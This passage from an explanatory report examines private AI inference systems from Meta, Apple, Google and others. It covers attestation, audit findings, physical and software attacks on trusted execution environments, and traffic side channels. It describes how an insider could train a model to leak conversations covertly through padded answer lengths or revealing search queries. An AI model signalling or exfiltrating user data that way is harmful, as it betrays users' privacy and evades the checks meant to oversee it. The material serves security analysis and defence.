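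The man's question now reaches a program called the orchestrator, which passes it to one or more models in other attested machines. The orchestrator has no database and writes no part of the request to storage. The model's server also discards its intermediate calculations when the request ends. Because the conversation is not stored, staff cannot review it later, the company cannot train on it, and an intruder who breaks in afterward will not find it.

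Discarding everything takes extra computing power. Because the server keeps nothing, the phone sends the whole conversation with each new message, and the model has to process it all again. Ordinary services often save the calculations for earlier turns and reuse them. Suppose a conversation has 20 turns, each 200 tokens (word fragments) long. A service that reuses its calculations processes 4,000 tokens in total, while one that starts again each turn processes 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 42,000. Models process existing text much faster than they generate new text, so the user may hardly notice the delay, but the operator pays for the extra computing.

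Finally, the machine encrypts the answer with a key that only it and the phone have, and sends it back through the relay or through WhatsApp's chat servers. An answer about alcohol markers in blood reveals almost the whole question, so it needs the same protection as the question. In Incognito Chat, the messages then disappear from the phone by default.

Meta can still see when a request arrives, roughly how much data it contains and, for some features, where it comes from. If the model searches the web, the search query leaves the sealed machine in plain text.

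### What Meta means by non-observability

The Meta white paper uses "Non-observability" as a paragraph heading, but for something narrower than the property defined earlier. Some of the models inside Private Processing are classifiers. The orchestrator encrypts what it sends them, but Meta runs the network between the machines and could measure the traffic. If a classifier returned the single word "safe" for most messages and a long list of warnings for a few, anyone measuring the size of its responses could tell which messages had caused warnings without decrypting any of them.

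Meta says it designed the system so that neither it nor WhatsApp can observe anything, such as the size of this traffic, that would let them infer a classifier's output. In the notation used earlier, the permitted leakage *L* must not include that output. If two conversations have the same length and timing but the classifier flags only one of them, Meta's view *V* must look the same for both.

The paragraph gives the goal but not the method. The usual approach is to pad every reply to the same length, but that may not be enough. If the orchestrator called a second classifier only when the first had found a problem, the extra connection would reveal the verdict despite the padding. To prevent this, the designers would have to make the orchestrator call both classifiers every time or send dummy traffic, and make the delays uniform too.

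This requirement is unusually demanding. Companies normally build classifiers to learn the results, but if a system fully met this requirement, Meta could not tell that its own misuse detector had flagged a particular conversation.

### Repairing a machine that nobody can enter

When an ordinary service breaks, engineers log in to the server and read its records, which often contain pieces of what users sent. Meta has disabled remote login and console access on Private Processing's production machines, so its engineers have to diagnose faults from the little information those machines output.

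A filter blocks all text log messages except those matching an allowlist. The engineers responsible for each program list the message patterns that help with troubleshooting and contain no user data. This is safer than listing forbidden content, because nobody can foresee every way a prompt might end up in an error message. The filter's rules are part of the attested software, so Meta cannot loosen them without changing the digest. Logs can leave without restriction only from the moment a machine starts until it has generated its connection keys. No user data has arrived by then, and the machine cannot return to this phase later.

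Meta also exports structured records with fixed fields, such as a request number, the operation and the type of error. These can include the program steps that led to a failure, after the software removes anything sensitive. A separate diagnostic tool lets engineers request certain measurements from outside and limits how often they can ask. Its crash reports leave out any memory that it cannot identify as program code, since that memory might hold someone's words.

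Finally, counters, such as the number of requests or errors, can reveal something about a user even though they contain only numbers. Suppose a machine counted refused requests and was serving only one person at four in the morning. If the counter rose by one, anyone reading it would learn that the model had refused that person's request. Meta still considers it safe to export all the counters that its services define without further filtering, because they contain only numbers. It partly addresses the risk by reporting processor and memory use only for the machine as a whole, at intervals it considers safe, and by having staff review every counter before export. Researchers can also inspect the code that produces the counters. But Meta's staff ultimately have to judge which numbers are harmless, and this becomes harder as fewer users share a machine.

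### Apple's version, and its move into Google's data centres

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, a year before Meta's white paper, for requests that are too demanding for the models on its phones and computers. The system has five requirements:

1. Stateless computation: the server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it.
2. Enforceable guarantees: technology imposes the protections, and they do not depend on an internal rule.
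3. No privileged runtime access: Apple's own engineers have no special way in, even during an outage.
4. Non-targetability: an attacker cannot single out one user without attacking the system broadly.
5. Verifiable transparency: researchers can check that the software in use is the software Apple has published.

Meta's principles include four of these under almost the same names, and its ban on remote login serves the purpose of the remaining one.

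Apple at first ran the system only on its own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026 it announced an extension to Google Cloud, using NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX (a TEE technology), and Google's Titan security chip. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's announcement, also explains that Apple had worked with Google to build its new models from the technology behind Gemini. The design therefore has to prevent both Apple, as the assistant's operator, and Google, as the host, from reading users' conversations.

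Meta's design relies on the TEE to keep out an untrusted host. Apple also uses a TEE, but it requires the host's software to be open to inspection and denies administrators privileged access to the host. An attacker who found a way to read a sealed virtual machine from the host would still have to get their own program onto a host that runs only approved software. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) explain in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the two companies developed an open-source version of the host software for this purpose.

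Two further measures guard against compromised hardware. Apple records every Google machine in the system in a public-key-style, append-only ledger that software can verify, which makes it harder to add a tampered server undetected. For components that could expose user data, attestation must also rely on security hardware from at least two independent vendors, so stealing one manufacturer's signing key is not enough to forge it. Meta's white paper, by contrast, treats collusion with its hardware vendors as out of scope.

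Apple said that it would publish all the binaries (the programs in machine-readable form) for anyone to inspect, a wider release than Meta's to eligible researchers. But it also said that the Google Cloud version would gain its full protections gradually over the summer preview, so early users did not yet have all of them.

### Google, Confer and Anthropic

Google launched its own system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025) describes Gemini models running on Google's own AI chips inside what Google calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves, with remote attestation and encryption between the device and the enclave. Google promises that even it cannot read the data. Yagnik presents the single integrated Google stack as an advantage, and it probably does make the system easier to build and run. It is also a drawback for a user who wants protection from Google,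 because fewer independent companies would have to take part in a deception.

Google first used Private AI Compute for two Pixel phone features: Magic Cue, which offers timely suggestions, and summaries of voice recordings. A company with such a system may not use it for its main assistant. Google, for example, can still read ordinary Gemini chats.

Confer, an assistant designed around private inference from the start, was introduced around the beginning of 2026 by Moxie Marlinspike, a co-creator of the encrypted messenger Signal. The user's device derives encryption keys from a passkey, a login credential that people typically unlock with a fingerprint or face. Those keys protect saved conversations, so Confer's servers store only encrypted text. New prompts go through an encrypted channel to an attested TEE. Confer publishes the source code of the software in the TEE and builds it reproducibly,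 so anyone can compile the code and check that its digest matches the one the hardware reports. Without the source code, a researcher would have to work backwards from the finished program to find out what it does, which is slow and easy to get wrong.

A June 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic sets out design principles and distinguishes three parties: the model's owner, the user who supplies the data, and the company that provides the servers. It treats keeping the user's data secret and keeping the model's weights secret as separate goals, and a system can pursue either or both. Developers have their own strong interest in protecting the weights, because anyone who stole a copy would have the model. The same hardware can protect both the weights and the user's data.

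But a TEE can hide a conversation from the host without hiding it from the developer. The paper makes it optional to let users verify what software handles their data and where the data goes, but non-observability requires this. Without it, according to the paper, users have to explicitly trust the model's owner. A company could truthfully advertise "confidential computing" while its own software inside the TEE saved every prompt.

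Attestation does not remove the need for trust. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that such systems have real benefits but do not offer the same kind of guarantees as end-to-end encryption, because users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, the outside network operators and the abuse-monitoring systems, among others. That is right, although the comparison makes encrypted messaging look slightly better than it is, since its users also have to trust the app on their phone. Private inference also depends on a chip that can protect data from whoever has physical possession of it.

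### Encrypted storage is a different promise

Companies also use the word "encrypted" for systems that protect only saved conversations. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, launched an assistant called Lumo in July 2025. Lumo encrypts a user's chat history with keys that Proton does not have, so someone who seized Proton's storage could not read the history. But at launch, Lumo's model ran on ordinary servers that Proton controlled, and these servers decrypted each prompt to answer it, though Proton promised not to log the prompts.

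Lumo's archive has privacy by architecture, but its inference has only privacy by policy. This is still much better than a readable archive, because most of the harm from a breach or a change of policy comes from years of accumulated conversations, and Proton has none that it can read. But Proton could change its software to start recording new prompts, and users would have no technical way to find out. If Private Processing works as Meta describes, attestation and the log prevent Meta from making such a change undetected.

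Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in August 2025 that the company was "very serious" about adding encryption to ChatGPT, but gave no timeline. Temporary chats would probably come first. That November, while OpenAI was fighting a demand from The New York Times for 20 million conversations, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) that client-side encryption was on the company's "long-term roadmap" and that the planned security features were in active development. These features were meant to make private conversations inaccessible even to OpenAI, although automated systems would still look for safety problems and might pass the most serious ones to a small team of reviewers.

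In client-side encryption, the user's device encrypts the data with a key the company does not have. On its own, this can protect only stored conversations, as it does at Lumo. To keep new prompts from itself as well, OpenAI would need a trusted execution environment (TEE) or one of the slower cryptographic methods described below.

By early December 2026 OpenAI had not released client-side encryption for ChatGPT's ordinary users. In October it introduced locked chats, which users open with a four-digit PIN that protects against someone who picks up their phone. Anyone who resets a forgotten PIN loses the chats, and OpenAI's support staff cannot recover them. But Tronco (2026) explains in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* that locking a chat does not encrypt it end to end and changes neither how long OpenAI keeps it nor whether the company may train on it.

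On 25 November 2026, Altman announced that OpenAI had begun testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers; users with free accounts do not have access yet. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes attested hardware that processes prompts and answers without OpenAI being able to read them. The product is still in an alpha test and has no published price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report.

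### What sealed hardware costs, and what a phone can do instead

Sealed hardware slows a model down only slightly. In 2024, Zhu, Yin and colleagues ran the same language models on NVIDIA's H100 with its confidential mode on and off. The mode slowed typical queries by less than 7 per cent, and the largest models and longest inputs by close to zero. Most of the delay came from encrypting data as it moved between the main processor and the GPU. Large models spend much more time calculating than moving data, so encryption adds little to their total running time.

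Those measurements leave out the relay, the attestation and the repeated processing of old messages, so a complete service has more overhead than they show. Very large models are also harder to protect because they need several GPUs working together, and the fast link between GPUs is not encrypted on the generation of NVIDIA hardware that Meta uses. Meta is considering the newer Blackwell generation, which can encrypt this link. Apple's system on Google Cloud already uses Blackwell.

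The simplest alternative is to run the model on the user's own device. The phone or laptop stores the weights and computes the answer, so the prompt does not need to leave it. The user does not have to trust a server, a relay or a log, but still has to trust the device, its operating system and the app, any of which could send the text elsewhere. The user can test whether the model runs locally by disconnecting from the network and seeing if the assistant still works.

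A model that runs on a phone is less capable, mostly because the phone's memory limits its size. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Even if each parameter took only half a byte, a model with one trillion would need 500 gigabytes, many times the memory of any phone. A model with three billion would need 1.5 gigabytes and fit easily. Apple's on-device model of 2024 was about that size, and Apple measured it writing 30 tokens a second on an iPhone 15 Pro, faster than most people read. But Apple sends complex reasoning and tasks that require tools to its cloud, and Google built Private AI Compute because phones couldn't handle some features.

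A powerful home computer narrows the gap. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in August 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched, on benchmarks, the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. A model that far behind would probably be good enough to answer a question about a blood test, but it may not be good enough to help with a difficult legal dispute or to work alone for hours. Most people also do not own such a card.

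### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Homomorphic encryption is a more ambitious approach that lets the server calculate without decrypting the prompt. If *E*(*a*) and *E*(*b*) are the encrypted forms of *a* and *b*, the server can combine them into *E*(*a* + *b*) or *E*(*a* × *b*) without learning any of the values. The phone encrypts the prompt, the server runs the model on the encrypted numbers, and the phone decrypts the result with a key that never leaves the phone.

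Most of a language model's work is addition and multiplication, so a server can in principle run the model on encrypted numbers. Two things make this slow. Each encrypted number contains a little random noise for security, and the noise grows with every multiplication until the server has to run a slow procedure to reduce it. Models also use functions other than sums and products, such as the one that turns scores into probabilities, and designers have to approximate these with long polynomials.

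With homomorphic encryption, the user's privacy depends on mathematics and the user's own device, so the user doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer or the developer. The encryption doesn't guarantee that the server's answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues reported in *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive* (2024) that, even with GPUs, their method took 37.3 seconds and used 164 megabytes of data for one run of a model from the BERT family. Such models have roughly a hundred million parameters and classify text instead of writing it. Without encryption, an ordinary GPU needs a few milliseconds for the same run, and an assistant has to run a far larger model for every token of its answer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concluded in 2025 that homomorphic encryption was not yet mature enough for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed.

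Secure multi-party computation divides the work among several servers, none of which can read the data. To hide a number *x*, the phone picks two random numbers *x*₁ and *x*₂ and sets *x*₃ = *x* − *x*₁ − *x*₂, using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, as a clock does at twelve. In one common arrangement, the first server receives *x*₁ and *x*₂, the second *x*₂ and *x*₃, and the third *x*₃ and *x*₁. Each server lacks one of the three numbers, and without it the other two look random.

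To add two hidden numbers *x* and *y*, each server adds its own shares. To multiply them, the servers divide up the nine terms of the product (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃)(*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃). For each term, at least one server has both shares it needs. The first server can compute *x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₁*y*₂ + *x*₂*y*₁, and the other two can compute three terms each in the same way. The servers then have to exchange masked results before they can continue. A language model performs billions of multiplications in many successive layers, so the servers spend much of their time communicating, even though they can exchange results in large batches.

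Dong and colleagues used three servers of this kind in *PUMA* (2023) to run LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Each token took about five minutes, so a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours. A single GPU running the same model at 50 tokens a second is about 15,000 times faster. The figures for both cryptographic methods are several years old, and newer work and hardware will have improved on them, but even a hundredfold improvement would leave an assistant too slow for conversation.

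With multi-party computation, the user has to trust the servers' operators not to combine their shares, because any two of the three could reconstruct the prompt. If the developer ran all three servers, it could read the whole conversation. The servers therefore need to belong to separate organisations with little reason to cooperate, each paying for its own hardware.

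## How well the technical barriers hold against the developer itself

Companies usually buy confidential computing to protect data from other parties. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a trusted execution environment (TEE) as separating the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. If a hospital analyses patient records on rented servers, the cloud company runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel secures it, and the hospital controls the data and chooses the software.

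A private assistant separates the roles less clearly. When the man with the blood test uses Incognito Chat, he supplies only the question. The system has to keep Meta out, but Meta owns the machines, writes the software inside the sealed virtual machines, and ships the app that checks the attestation.

Before launch, Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine WhatsApp's Private Processing system. In *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, the company's Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) assumed that Meta's own engineers might deploy malicious code, reroute traffic or gain lasting physical access to the machines.

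A few dishonest engineers are a weaker adversary than the whole company. For instance, the auditors advised Meta to separate the employees who can change WhatsApp's code and read Private Processing's logs from those who can change traffic routes and read detailed records of incoming requests. This would stop an engineer acting alone, but Meta's management could still get the data by assigning one person from each group.

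### Whom the user still has to trust

Several outside parties help keep Meta from seeing the man's question. Each has a different job, so what Meta could learn depends on which of them cooperates with it.

| Party | What the user trusts it to do | What Meta could do with its secret help |
|---|---|---|
| AMD and NVIDIA (chips) | Build sound hardware and guard their signing keys | Pass off an ordinary server as a sealed one and read questions |
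| Cloudflare (log) | Sign and keep an honest record of the software | Run software that researchers never see, and read questions |
| Fastly (relay and keys) | Hide users' addresses and give everyone the same keys | Work out who sent a request and steer it to a chosen machine |
| App stores | Deliver the same app to everyone | Give one person an app that skips the checks |
| Researchers and auditors | Look for malicious code and report it | Leave a malicious version in the log unchallenged |

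If only Cloudflare helped, Meta could read questions but could not easily tell who had asked them. If Fastly helped as well, Meta could read a chosen person's conversations. Hess and colleagues excluded both kinds of collusion from their review and noted that the separation between Fastly and Meta is contractual. The architecture therefore again relies on a promise, although two companies would have to break it together.

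Changing the app may be the simplest way for Meta to get around the other barriers. WhatsApp's checks rely on AMD's root key, Cloudflare's public key and minimum firmware versions, all of which are stored in the app. An update could remove those checks or copy the user's question before encrypting it. Changing the app for everyone would be risky for Meta because researchers could inspect it, but a version sent to one person would be much harder to notice.

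An app can leak user data even when its developer doesn't intend it to. The auditors found that WhatsApp could record the text of some failed responses from the sealed machines in its diagnostic logs, which authorised Meta engineers can read. The logging plan kept such data for up to 90 days. The auditors rated the problem low in severity, and Meta left it unresolved, relying on code review to keep sensitive data out of the logs.

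Apple controls even more of the chain, because it also makes the phone and its operating system. Its devices accept only server software that Apple has approved, which keeps Google from substituting its own software but doesn't restrain Apple. A user worried about Apple therefore has to rely on outsiders to inspect what Apple publishes.

### What the auditors found

Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on Meta's system in February 2025, with full access to the source code. They found no sign that Meta could see users' data during processing or that the servers kept it afterwards. They also reported 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, and several of these would have let an insider read messages while every check on the phone still passed.

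One flaw was that the digest in the attestation covered the virtual machine's software but not the settings that the host machine passed to it at startup. An insider could have used one of these settings to make the virtual machine load an extra program that copied out users' messages. The phone would still have received the correct digest and connected. Meta fixed this by accepting only a fixed set of settings and checking their contents. The auditors found a similar gap in the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system, and Meta added those tables to the measurement.

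Another flaw in the version the auditors tested let an attacker reuse an old attestation. Someone who broke into a sealed machine once and took its key and signed report could have impersonated that machine from an ordinary server indefinitely. Phones now send a random number with each request, which was missing from the tested version and makes a stolen report useless for the next connection.

The auditors also objected that WhatsApp accepted any genuine AMD chip, wherever it was. Researchers had extracted signing keys from some older AMD processors, and the keys were available online. An insider could have used such a key to make an ordinary server look sealed. Meta responded by publishing a digest of each authorised chip's certificate in Cloudflare's log. This exposes unauthorised chips, but outsiders cannot tell whether a listed chip is intact, so the auditors marked the issue as partly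 resolved.

By August 2025 Meta had resolved 16 issues and partly resolved four. The eight still open were all of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits, which did the audit, writes in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* that Meta patched the vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model. This is slightly generous, because the full report lists two of the eight high-severity issues as only partly resolved, the one about chips and another about how easily outsiders can check the software.

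Trail of Bits concluded that TEEs can support private AI features, since the flaws lay in how Meta used the hardware, not in the basic idea. It mainly advises treating anything outside the measurement as hostile and testing what happens when a component misbehaves. In one such test, the auditors altered a file so that it no longer matched the log. The checking program reported an error, but the main service started anyway.

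The audit worked, because Meta fixed serious flaws before anyone used the product. But the first version had eight serious problems even though Meta's engineers are among the best-resourced in the industry. Trail of Bits expects other companies to make the same mistakes, and a smaller developer that advertises a sealed assistant without an audit has probably made some of them.

### Attacks on the hardware

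In 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks that let someone with physical access to a server defeat its TEE cheaply. Each attack used an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and its memory. Earlier estimates had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

- Battering RAM, by a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used about $50 of parts. It broke the protection of Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE, and of AMD's SEV-SNP, the kind Meta uses, on servers with DDR4 memory.
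- WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, cost under $1,000. It extracted an attestation key from SGX, also on DDR4.
- *TEE.fail*, again from Georgia Tech and Purdue, extended the work to the newer DDR5 memory. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, puts its equipment at about $1,000.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way the chips encrypt memory. The same value stored at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes, so someone watching the memory can learn to recognise values that recur. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) describes this as building a dictionary from encrypted to plain data. Intel's early SGX chips varied the encryption each time, but they could protect only a small amount of memory. Manufacturers gave up that defence so that they could protect whole virtual machines, and a large language model needs that much memory to run.

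According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail extracted cryptographic keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. It also obtained attestation keys that made it possible to defeat NVIDIA's confidential mode and run AI workloads unprotected while the attestation checks still passed. The work covered AMD's newest server processors, which have a feature designed to hide encrypted memory from software on the host. This feature does not stop an interposer, which reads the memory wires directly.

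Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reported that neither intended to issue mitigations. Both companies consider this kind of physical attack outside the protection they promise for their chips. That position is defensible when customers rent servers from a large cloud company, because the attacker would be a burglar or a corrupt technician who has to get past guards and cameras and work unnoticed.

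Meta lists standard physical security among its defences. This protects users from intruders but not from Meta, because the operator controls the guards and cameras. An operator can take a server out of its rack, attach whatever it likes and spend a month working on it, and nobody outside the company would know.

How much an operator would gain depends on what it extracts. Suppose it taps one machine out of 1,000 and the system assigns requests at random. A person who asks one question a day has about a 31 per cent chance of reaching the tapped machine at least once in a year (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.31). The relay and the random routing therefore make this a poor way to spy on a particular person, even if someone breaks the hardware. A stolen attestation key is far more useful, because the operator can use it to set up as many false machines as it needs.

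Hess and colleagues recommended locked enclosures with numbered seals, power switches that erase a machine's keys when someone opens it, and outside inspectors to confirm the seals are intact. The inspectors matter most, because Meta could replace seals that only its own staff check.

Another remedy is to have one company write the software and another hold the machines, as Apple does by extending its system into Google's data centres. Apple cannot easily attach a device to Google's servers, and Google cannot put its own software on them without Apple's approval. TEE.fail slightly weakens Apple's safeguard of relying on two independent vendors, because it defeated Intel's and NVIDIA's protections together. Google, the third vendor in the system, also houses the machines. Even so, renting from a rival may protect users from Apple better than Apple's own data centres do.

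Software attacks require only administrator access to the host, which an operator also has. Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, which in 2023 became the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering, and a flaw that Google found in 2025 in how AMD chips check updates to their internal code. AMD could fix both with updates, so it is important that a phone refuses chips that haven't been updated. The auditors found that WhatsApp had trusted the version number in the chip's own report, which compromised firmware could falsify. WhatsApp now checks the number against AMD's signed certificate.

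A host can also watch which parts of memory a virtual machine accesses, even if it cannot read them. Before a model processes a question, a program called a tokeniser looks up each word fragment in a table, and the pattern of lookups could reveal the words. The auditors did not attempt this and recommended further study. Their suggestions included doing the lookups on the user's phone.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

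Encryption hides the words in a message but not its size or timing. Assistants usually send an answer a few tokens at a time as the model generates it, so anyone watching the connection sees a series of packets whose sizes and timing depend on the answer. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether these patterns were enough to identify a conversation's topic.

Researchers sent 28 language models many versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed with thousands of unrelated questions, and recorded the encrypted traffic. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing alone. For many models, the classifiers scored above 98 per cent on a measure that combines the share of target conversations they catch with the share of the conversations they flag that are correct.

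A high score on a balanced test can mean little when the target is rare, so the researchers also estimated performance with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target. For many models, a classifier could still find 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations without a false alarm. In a million conversations, 100 of them about money laundering, it would flag 5 to 20 of those 100 and no others. An internet provider or a government could use such a classifier to list people to investigate.

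OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer. Mistral made a similar change, and xAI also deployed a defence. McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, sending tokens in larger batches, and inserting dummy packets. All three made the classifiers less accurate, but none stopped them completely.

For an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, this leak is useful only to outsiders, since OpenAI can already read the text. In a sealed system, the developer can't read the text either, but it can observe more than any internet provider because the traffic crosses its own network. The developer also trains the model, and Hess and colleagues pointed out that Meta's engineers could train a model to give unusually long answers whenever a question contained certain keywords, padded with characters the user cannot see. The engineers could then identify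 those conversations by size without decrypting anything.

The auditors suggested Padmé, a method that rounds message sizes up to a limited set of sizes. For a message of *L* bytes, let *E* = ⌊log₂ *L*⌋ and *S* = ⌊log₂ *E*⌋ + 1. Padmé rounds *L* up to the next multiple of 2^(*E* − *S*). For a 9,000-byte answer, *E* is 13 and *S* is 4, so the step is 2⁹ = 512 and the padded answer is 9,216 bytes. Every answer between 8,705 and 9,216 bytes is padded to that same size, which adds only 2.4 per cent to the 9,000-byte answer.

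Padding of this kind hides small differences in length between ordinary answers but not a deliberate signal, since an answer ten times the normal length would still stand out after rounding. The auditors therefore also recommended a strict maximum length. Meta agreed that the leak existed but considered it minor because it would reveal little, and only about unidentified users. The issue was still open in August 2025.

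Timing can weaken that anonymity. A phone collects its anonymous credential while logged in and uses it later through the relay. If the delay is predictable, someone with logs of both events can match them, especially in a region with few users. Meta said it would change how phones fetch credentials, and it expected such matching to become difficult as traffic grew. Growth should help in busy regions, but it will help less when someone asks a question in a quiet region in the middle of the night.

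### Who has checked the code

A transparency log deters a developer only if somebody examines the software behind the entries. The auditors judged Meta by a standard of "eventual transparency", under which malicious code may run for a time as long as someone is likely to discover it in the end. They thought the first version failed even this test because a single engineer could have altered one component by hand, probably without outsiders or Meta's own security staff ever noticing.

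Meta has since tied each component to a recorded source or a fixed checksum. But in August 2025 outsiders still could not build the complete software from public source code and compare digests, as they can with Confer's software. They had to inspect the compiled programs instead, where changing a single instruction may be enough to create a back door.

Meta updates the basic machine image about once a week, which adds to researchers' work. When a release contains a security fix that a supplier has asked Meta to keep secret, Meta may withhold the programs from researchers, typically for up to 90 days. Because machine images expire after about three weeks, researchers might first see such a version two months after Meta stopped using it. If the version was malicious, they could still prove it because its digest would be in the log, but this would not help the people whose questions it had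 handled.

Outsiders have examined the system, though mostly at Meta's invitation. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes one of two audits. According to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*, NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the work and found a strong privacy posture with critical dependencies. The two audits produced 49 findings, 21 of them from NCC Group, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Meta deserves credit for publishing so many faults, since a company that wanted only a certificate could have kept the details private.

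Both audits began in early 2025 and covered the feature that summarises messages. Incognito Chat came a year later. Since the audits, Meta has begun running its applications in containers, which are separate compartments inside the virtual machine. Trail of Bits saw only a proposal for the containers and warned that a compromised one might falsify part of the attestation. It recommended checking each container against the transparency log before loading it, which Meta says it now does. The auditors also did not review the log filter that prevents users' words from leaving the machine, or the software that Fastly and Cloudflare run.

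Apple promises wider access than Meta. Besides publishing the binaries for its Google Cloud system, it will let researchers in its bounty programme experiment on live machines in a research mode. Open access matters because a company that chooses who is "eligible", as Meta does, can exclude its most persistent critics. But open access doesn't guarantee that anyone will inspect the system, since outsiders may never be paid for the work.

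### How much "cannot read" promises

None of these server systems is fully non-observable under the strictest version of the definition given earlier, which counts everything a developer could see by quietly changing its own software. Meta could tamper with its own hardware, send someone an altered app, or log a malicious program and hope that nobody examines it. "Cannot read" here means that Meta cannot read the man's question without deliberately attacking its own product, and that most such attacks need an outside accomplice or risk leaving evidence.

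A sealed system gives users much more protection from the developer than a promise does. In an ordinary chat, an authorised employee can read a user's question for any reason listed in the developer's privacy policy, and the developer can add reasons. The user is unlikely to find out. Reading the question in a sealed system would require several people to build something whose only purpose is to get around the protections the company publicly claims, and any of them might refuse or talk to a journalist.

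The protection is strongest against reading everybody's conversations for years, because a malicious program that handles all requests has to stay in the log, and each new release gives researchers another chance to find it. It is weaker against a short operation with physical access to a few machines, which might leave no public trace. A sealed assistant is therefore more useful to people worried about a company collecting their data than to those who fear that a powerful organisation is targeting them personally. People in the second group would be safer with a model on their own computer.

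An attacker also has to be in place before a user's question arrives, because the system keeps no archive of past conversations. The remaining risk to them is that someone recorded the encrypted traffic and will keep it until a quantum computer can break the encryption. The auditors raised this in 2025, and Meta replied that it was working on encryption designed to withstand such computers.

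## What a sealed model can still send out

The software inside a sealed machine can still send information out, even though the barriers around the machine stop Meta from looking in. Researchers can check ordinary programs for this by inspecting the code. But an assistant's answers and searches come from a language model, whose behaviour no engineer wrote line by line.

### What a digest of the weights proves

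The checks on Incognito Chat also cover the weights file that a sealed machine loads. A matching digest proves that the machine loaded exactly that file, but it doesn't prove what the model will do with a question.

A program's digest has the same limit, but researchers can also read the program. If the program copies prompts to an outside address, a patient reader can find the instruction that does it. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and no single number makes the model mention a user's employer. Researchers can trace some behaviours to patterns inside a model, but they cannot yet rule a behaviour out by inspecting the weights. They have to run the model repeatedly and watch what it does, because assistants usually pick their words partly at random.

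Meta keeps its model's weights and system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model) private, so outsiders can test the model only by using it as everyone else does. Meta stresses that the private files contain no code and that its machines load models in a weights-only format. This removes a real risk, since some model file formats can run a hidden program when opened. But a model can leak information without a hidden program if its ordinary output can reach the outside. An engineer who could train a model to pad its answers as a signal, as the auditors feared, could also train it to put revealing words into a web search.

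Apple's promise to publish its binaries does not mention weights or prompts. Its system on Google Cloud also handles tasks in which the model uses tools, and tools give a model more ways to send information out than plain chat does.

### Web search in Private Processing

A model's training data doesn't include the latest news or sports scores, so it may need to search the web for them. In Private Processing, when the model inside the sealed machine detects that a prompt needs fresh information, it writes a search query based on the prompt and any relevant earlier conversation. The query goes in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to an outside search company, and the results return to the sealed machine. Both Meta and the search company can read the query.

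Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each user prompt to five queries, so one prompt can send out 500 characters. A standard English keyboard has 95 printable characters, counting the space, so each character can carry at most log₂ 95 ≈ 6.57 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. One prompt can therefore send out at most 500 × 6.57 ≈ 3,300 bits. Singling out one person among eight billion takes log₂(8 × 10⁹) ≈ 33 bits, which could be encoded in six characters.

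Real searches carry far less information than that maximum, because English is predictable and carries only about one bit per character. At that rate, 500 characters carry about 500 bits, which is still 15 times what it takes to single out one person. The limits also reset with every prompt, so a conversation of 20 prompts could send out 10,000 characters.

Under the earlier definition of non-observability, the permitted leakage *L* must now include the text of the queries. The system can still meet the definition, because two conversations that produce the same queries can otherwise look the same to Meta. But engineers can no longer predict what *L* will reveal, because the model writes new queries in each conversation.

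### Why a search without a name can identify someone

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers for researchers. It had replaced the customers' names with numbers. Within days, reporters at The New York Times had identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, partly because she had searched for landscapers in her town and for people who shared her surname.

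AOL's numbers linked three months of one person's searches, whereas Meta says that it does not associate queries with the user's identity. This is an improvement, because the reporters relied on combining many searches, but one search can still be enough to identify someone. Suppose the man with the blood test works on a small ferry and asks whether the rules have changed this year. The model might search for "ferry deckhand alcohol blood test rules Tobermory 2026", which uses 54 of the 100 characters it is allowed. Anyone who knows the harbour could narrow that down to a handful of people.

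Once a search reveals a name, finding out more about the person is cheap. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) reports that an AI agent with web search could build a detailed profile of an individual for the price of a cup of coffee, and that the agent found more facts than human experts did.

Meta has several safeguards, which do different amounts of work:

| Safeguard | What it achieves | What it leaves open |
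|---|---|---|
| Queries carry no user identity | Meta does not file the search under an account | The words themselves may identify the user |
| The model and its prompts aim to send only what is necessary | Typical queries contain fewer details | Outsiders cannot inspect the weights or prompts |
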